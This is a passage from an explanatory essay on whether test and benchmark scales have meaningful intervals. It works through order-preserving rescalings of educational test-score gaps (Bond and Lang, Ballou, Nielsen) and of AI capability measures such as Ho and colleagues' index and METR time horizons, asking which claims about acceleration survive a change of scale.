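In every item of C-test ONE, the test-taker has to continue a pattern. Many important tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter, have no single correct answer that a program could reproduce. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as the next step, with difficulty based on the length of the shortest description of a winning strategy. A game with complicated rules could then be easy if a simple strategy wins it.

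*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory differently, in a test it describes as "human-agnostic". Hernández-Orallo objects that the test uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, doesn't exclude rival continuations, and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. His own test makes such knowledge part of the scale, though he acknowledges that its English items lean heavily on Western culture. Relying on cultural knowledge is a flaw if we want to measure reasoning alone, but if we want to measure how well a system uses what it knows, removing that knowledge would remove part of the ability.

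No people have taken C-test ONE. The earlier human results can't be compared with the models' results, because the original C-test measured bits on a different machine. For a fair comparison, people would have to take the same items under the same conditions as the models, and researchers would have to test for measurement invariance. For example, someone who has never watched snooker may need to be told the full order of the balls, which a snooker fan may already know.

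If bits under Qwen3-14B predicted human success poorly, researchers could look for a reference machine that works more like a person. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* restricts programs to those that a model of human thinking with limited resources could run. A system built this way solved 28 of 38 number series from an IQ test, more than the average person, while the mathematical programs Maple, Mathematica and WolframAlpha solved 9, 9 and 12. This suggests that human-like limits help a system find the patterns test designers intended, but it doesn't show that the resulting bits predict which series people find hard. If people and AI systems had different reference machines, 100 bits on one scale might not equal 100 bits on the other, so researchers would still need shared items to link the scales.

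## Which conclusions survive a change of scale

The intervals of every ability scale described so far are open to dispute, but many published claims don't depend on intervals. We can test whether a claim depends on them by changing the scale and checking whether the claim still holds.

### A procedure for testing claims

1. Write the claim as a comparison of numbers. "Progress accelerated", for example, means that one gain was larger than an earlier one over the same length of time.
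2. Decide which transformations the evidence allows. If the scores give only an order, it allows every order-preserving transformation. Evidence about the intervals can rule some of these out.
3. Look for an allowed transformation that makes the claim false. If one exists, the claim depends on the choice of scale.
4. Compare the difference with the measurement error, because a claim can hold on every scale and still be the result of chance.

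The table applies the procedure to scores that give only an order.

| Claim | Does it hold on every allowed scale? | What would support it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model A overtook model B | Yes | |
| The model beats 90% of these people | Yes | |
| Group A has a higher average than group B | Only if A's scores dominate B's | Intervals, or limits on them |
| The gap between A and B widened | Only in special cases | An order of the two gaps |
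| Progress accelerated | No | An order of the two gains |
| C is twice as capable as A | No | A unit and a true zero |

The conclusion that the gap between two models widened survives any order-preserving change of scale if one model's score stays the same. Suppose model A rises from 60% to 70% on a benchmark while model B stays at 50%. The gap widened on every such scale, because the new gap, from 50% to 70%, contains the old one, from 50% to 60%. If B had risen from 50% to 55%, the gap would have widened only if A's gain from 60% to 70% was larger than B's gain. These gains lie on different parts of the scale, so an order-preserving transformation could make either one larger.

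If model B improves on model A, and model C improves on model B, the two gains always lie on different parts of the scale, because the first ends where the second begins. Ranks alone therefore cannot show that progress accelerated.

We can check whether a conclusion about group averages holds on every order-preserving scale by comparing the share of each group above every possible cut-off. This works because we can build any such scale out of small steps, each of which adds points for everyone above some cut-off. The gap between two averages widens on every scale only if the gap between these shares widens at some cut-off and narrows at none.

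*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) gives an example with two Black and two white children. They take a test of three skills, each requiring the one before. The Black children have mastered 0 and 2 skills, and the white children 1 and 2. A year later, every child has mastered one more.

| Cut-off | Gap in the share who reach it | Gap a year later |
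|---|---|---|
| At least 1 skill | 50 points | 0 points |
| At least 2 skills | 0 points | 50 points |
| All 3 skills | 0 points | 0 points |

If we count skills, the gap between the averages stays at half a skill. But the gap narrowed at one cut-off and widened at another, so the trend depends on how much each skill is worth. If the skills are reading English, reading Latin and speaking Latin, most people would value reading English far more than reading Latin, and the gap almost closes. If they are reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, the gap grows if recognising letters is worth more than reciting the alphabet, as it may be.

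### The reading gap from kindergarten to third grade

Bond and Lang applied this idea to a dispute about the reading gap between Black and white children in the United States. Earlier research had found that the gap is modest when children start school and widens quickly in the first few years. Bond and Lang asked how much of the widening depended on the test's scale.

Bond and Lang used two surveys. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K) followed children who started kindergarten in 1998, and Bond and Lang analyzed 11,414 of them. The Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (CNLSY) provided about 2,800 scores in each grade. For each survey, they searched for the order-preserving scales on which the gap grew least and most. With the ECLS-K, they searched sixth-degree polynomials, which are flexible curves, and rejected any that reversed the order of two scores.

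They also looked for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. The table gives the gaps, in standard deviations, from the October 2012 version of the paper.

| Survey and scale | Kindergarten | Third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| ECLS-K, best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |
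| CNLSY, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
| CNLSY, best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

Depending on the scale, the gap in the ECLS-K might have barely grown or grown almost sevenfold. In the CNLSY, it might have nearly disappeared. Every scale in the table ranks the children who took a given test in the same order.

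The results vary so much partly because the children's scores hardly overlapped between grades. About 95% of the children entering kindergarten in the ECLS-K scored below the lowest third-grade score. A scale can therefore stretch or compress the kindergarten scores with little effect on the third-grade ones. The same problem arises if every old AI model scores lower than every new one.

Some of these scales are hard to believe. In the CNLSY, the most extreme scales are close to staircases, with almost no difference between scores on the same step. In the ECLS-K, the scale with the least growth puts most third graders in a narrow band, with a few far above or below it. Bond and Lang reply that we don't know what the distribution of children's ability should look like, and that wealth in the United States is also very unevenly distributed. A staircase would even make sense for kindergarten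 children if they differed only in whether they had mastered a few basic skills.

We can also vary the children's ranks and the spacing of their scores separately. If every child in the ECLS-K had kept the same rank from kindergarten to third grade, the gap on the original scale would still have grown by 0.09 standard deviations, because the scores were spaced differently in third grade. That is about a quarter of the growth originally reported.

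Bond and Lang found that the test score gap between Black and white children at the start of kindergarten was close to zero on every scale they tried, after they adjusted for a few family characteristics such as socioeconomic status and the number of children's books at home. The adjusted gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations in favour of Black children, although the unadjusted gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.47. By third grade, the adjusted gap favoured white children by 0.17 to 0.31 standard deviations, so its size again depended on the scale.

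### Value-added scores for teachers

School systems sometimes judge teachers by "value added", an estimate of how much the teacher contributed to the pupils' gains. These estimates compare gains that start from different levels, so they need a test scale with equal intervals.

Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, shows why people might doubt the intervals even if the scores come from a Rasch model. One student can answer two of seven questions on basic addition, subtraction and simple charts, and another can answer two of seven on topics such as fractions, percentages and algebra. On a Rasch scale, both need the same increase in ability to answer all seven. Ballou asked 108 staff and graduate students in education which student would have to learn more mathematics to do so. Only 15 said the amounts were equal, while 47 said the student with the harder questions had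 more to learn and 33 said there was no way to tell. The survey was informal, but it suggests that the Rasch unit isn't what most of them meant by "more mathematics".

On many such scales, pupils also seem to learn less each year as they get older. In one large set of reading results from 2005, the average score rose 14.7 points between second and third grade but only 1.9 between eighth and ninth. Either older pupils learn much less, or the scale compresses their gains.

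Ballou rescaled the mathematics results of 98,760 pupils in a southern state, using a gently curved transformation that made the median pupil's gain about the same in every grade. To keep their place in the distribution between second and third grade, pupils at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as much as pupils at the 10th percentile did on the original scale, but 7.9 times as much on the new one. Between seventh and eighth grade, the ratio was 1.13 on the original scale and 2.35 on the new one.

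The transformation could make a large difference to a teacher whose pupils are mostly strong or mostly weak, even though it looks mild on a chart. Some researchers try to avoid the problem by grouping pupils with similar earlier scores and comparing each pupil's gain with the group's average. Ballou objects that this merely treats the groups' average gains as equal, which amounts to choosing another scale.

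### What ordinal methods can establish

Ballou's alternative is to use only who scored higher than whom. For groups, we can measure how often a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. *Estimating Achievement Gaps* estimates gaps using only the number of pupils in a few ordered categories, such as "basic" and "proficient". The estimates are in standard deviations, but don't change if someone rescales the original scores.

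These methods measure only the gap in ranks. In the example with four children, the white child outscores the Black child in two of the four possible pairings, scores lower in one and ties in one. The counts are the same a year later, so the gap in ranks is unchanged. But if one skill is worth much more than another, the gap in what the children can do has changed. Bond and Lang therefore warn against treating stable ranks as proof that a gap is stable.

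Ordinal methods, which use only the order of scores, can reveal a change that an average conceals, as well as cast doubt on a finding. In *The Income-Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality*, Nielsen (2023) compared young Americans from high- and low-income households in 1980 and 1997. The gap in reading narrowed unambiguously, while the change in mathematics was ambiguous. In a 2015 draft of the paper, Nielsen reported that the usual methods, which treat the scores as interval data, had suggested no change in the gap.

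Researchers can also consider only scales that are reasonably close to the original. *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* (Nielsen, 2015) defines a distance between scales and calculates how wrong an estimated gap could be if the true scale is within a given distance of the one used. The worst cases again look like staircases, with thresholds separated by flat regions. A claim that fails only for scales far from the original is more credible than one that fails when the scale is bent slightly. But researchers still have to decide how far the original scale might be from the true one.

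### Three AI models on two scales

We can apply the same procedure to AI. Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts the values of their capability index, C, into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula's output has no stated unit, but it must be in minutes, because the formula gives about 4 for GPT-4 and 181 for GPT-5, and METR's own estimates for these models are about 4 minutes and 2 to 3 hours.

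| Model | C | Gain in C | Time horizon from the formula | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 min | |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 23 min | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 min | 158 |

The steps are nearly equal in C, but in minutes the second is about eight times as large as the first. The improvement from model to model therefore looks steady in C and explosive in minutes. In both columns, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5, which is ahead of GPT-4.

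The second gain is larger in both columns, but a scale that slightly compressed high values of C would reverse this. The comparison also fails the last step of the procedure, because the two gains differ by only 0.07 units, which is less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's position on the index.

A forecast can also seem much larger on one scale than on the other. If the best models kept gaining 0.55 units a year for three years, they would gain 1.65 units in total, or about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. According to the formula, that gain would multiply the time horizon by about 440.

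Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that had both values and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a single set of science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that the index helps to predict the length of the tasks a model can do. It doesn't show which scale has equal steps in ability, because the formula only converts one into the other. It also doesn't show that the two measures independently confirm the acceleration of 2024, since both could be distorted in the same way.

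### Anchoring scores to outcomes

Another way to get intervals is to tie the scores to an outcome that already has a unit, such as money or years of education. Economists call this anchoring. In the simplest version, we replace each test score with the average outcome of the people who got that score. If pupils who score 40 complete an average of 12 years of education, and those who score 50 complete an average of 14, the 10-point gap becomes a gap of two years.

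In *The Black-White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2017) returned to their earlier question with this method, replacing each score with the average education that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. At first, the gap still seemed to grow rapidly in the early school years, but random errors in the scores make anchored gaps too small. If a true difference of 10 points corresponds to one year of education and half of the variation in scores is noise, an observed difference of 10 points corresponds to only half a year.

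After Bond and Lang corrected for these errors, the gap was large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, whereas on the original scales it grew rapidly. The corrected gap has a clear meaning because it is measured in the years of education that the scores predict.

Nielsen anchored the test-score gap between income groups to later outcomes in the 1980 cohort. The narrowing of the gap between 1980 and 1997 was equivalent to about $30,000 to $50,000 in the present value of lifetime income, and 2 to 5 percentage points in high school and college completion rates. Readers can judge whether these amounts are large, which they couldn't do with test points. But Nielsen assumes that a given score corresponded to the same outcomes in the 1997 cohort as in the 1980 cohort.

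The spacing between test scores can depend on which outcome is used to set the scale. In 2008 the economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman tied test scores to adult outcomes, and Bond and Lang point out that the resulting scale depends on whether the anchor is wages or the logarithm of wages. Suppose people at three successive score levels earn $20,000, $30,000 and $42,000. The second step is larger than the first in dollars ($12,000 against $10,000) but smaller in percentages (40% against 50%). Choosing between the two scales requires a judgement, which test results cannot supply, about whether an extra $1,000 matters as much to someone who earns more.

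Ballou illustrates the same point with a factory that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines. A measurement theorist uses the output of each pair to construct an additive scale of workers' productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch then finds that the workers differ only in how much of the time they pay attention. Suppose three workers pay attention 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. The gaps between them are 20 and 30 points on the engineer's scale, but they are equal on the theorist's, because each worker produces 1.5 times as much as the one before. Both scales have real intervals, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about.

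Possible anchors for AI include the money a model earns, the hours it saves and its measured effect on productivity. Suppose a firm tries three successive models and records two benefits.

| Model | Hours saved per week | Value of errors prevented per week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $100 |
| B | 6 | $150 |
| C | 8 | $400 |

The gain in hours shrinks from 4 to 2, while the gain from preventing errors grows from $50 to $250. The firm can add the two if it puts a price on an hour. At $50 an hour, the total gain rises from $250 to $350, so progress sped up, but at $150 an hour it falls from $650 to $550, so progress slowed down.

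Anchoring a gain to hours or dollars measures what it was worth to this firm. Because both units have a true zero, it can also support claims such as "twice as valuable". It doesn't measure how much more able the model became, because the benefits also depend on the firm's tasks and on how well its employees use the model, and both can change while the model stays the same.

Converting test scores into the education or income they predict also takes time. Researchers have to wait years for children's outcomes, and Ballou notes that each new test needs its own conversion. AI developers often release a new model before anyone has measured the economic effects of the last one. Researchers could estimate the new model's effects from earlier models, but that would extend the conversion beyond the range where they had tested it.

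### The pragmatic defence of intervals

A pragmatic reply to the critics is that we can treat a scale's intervals as meaningful if the scale gives simple laws that predict new results. Ballou describes a similar view in psychometrics, that ability has no scale apart from the statistical model that defines it and that some models are more useful than others.

On this view, two patterns give Ho and colleagues' index some support. The capability scores of the best models rose along a fairly straight line over time, even though the fit used no release dates. The index also has a simple relationship with time horizons. We wouldn't expect either pattern if the scores were arbitrary labels.

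But a law can be equally simple on two scales. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C is the same trend as a time horizon that doubles about every four months. Both versions need only a starting point and a rate, and they predict the same results for future models. If those results occur, they support the law but give no reason to prefer either scale.

Bond and Lang searched for the most predictive scales. In the CNLSY, the best scales raised the correlation between a vocabulary test at age three and a reading test in kindergarten only from 0.32 to 0.35. Yet on the resulting reading scale, the gap between Black and white children shrank slightly by third grade instead of more than doubling. In the ECLS-K, a similar search raised the correlation more, from 0.54 to 0.62, and the gap still grew. So scales that predict almost equally well can show different trends, and choosing scales by the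 same criterion can produce a growing gap on one test but not on another.

The defence would be stronger if several independent laws were simple on the same scale and complicated on competing scales. For AI, these laws might relate capability to training compute, to the time people need for a task and to the value of the work. Researchers would have to choose the scale using some of these laws and then test it on the others.

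How much unequal intervals matter depends on the question. According to Bond and Lang, the psychologist Robert Thorndike argued in 1966 that they usually do little harm in rough studies of how two variables are related, but become a much more serious problem when researchers measure change. A distorted scale is therefore usually acceptable for studying whether models with higher scores tend to save more time. It is a bigger problem for a claim that AI progress has accelerated, because that claim compares one change with another.
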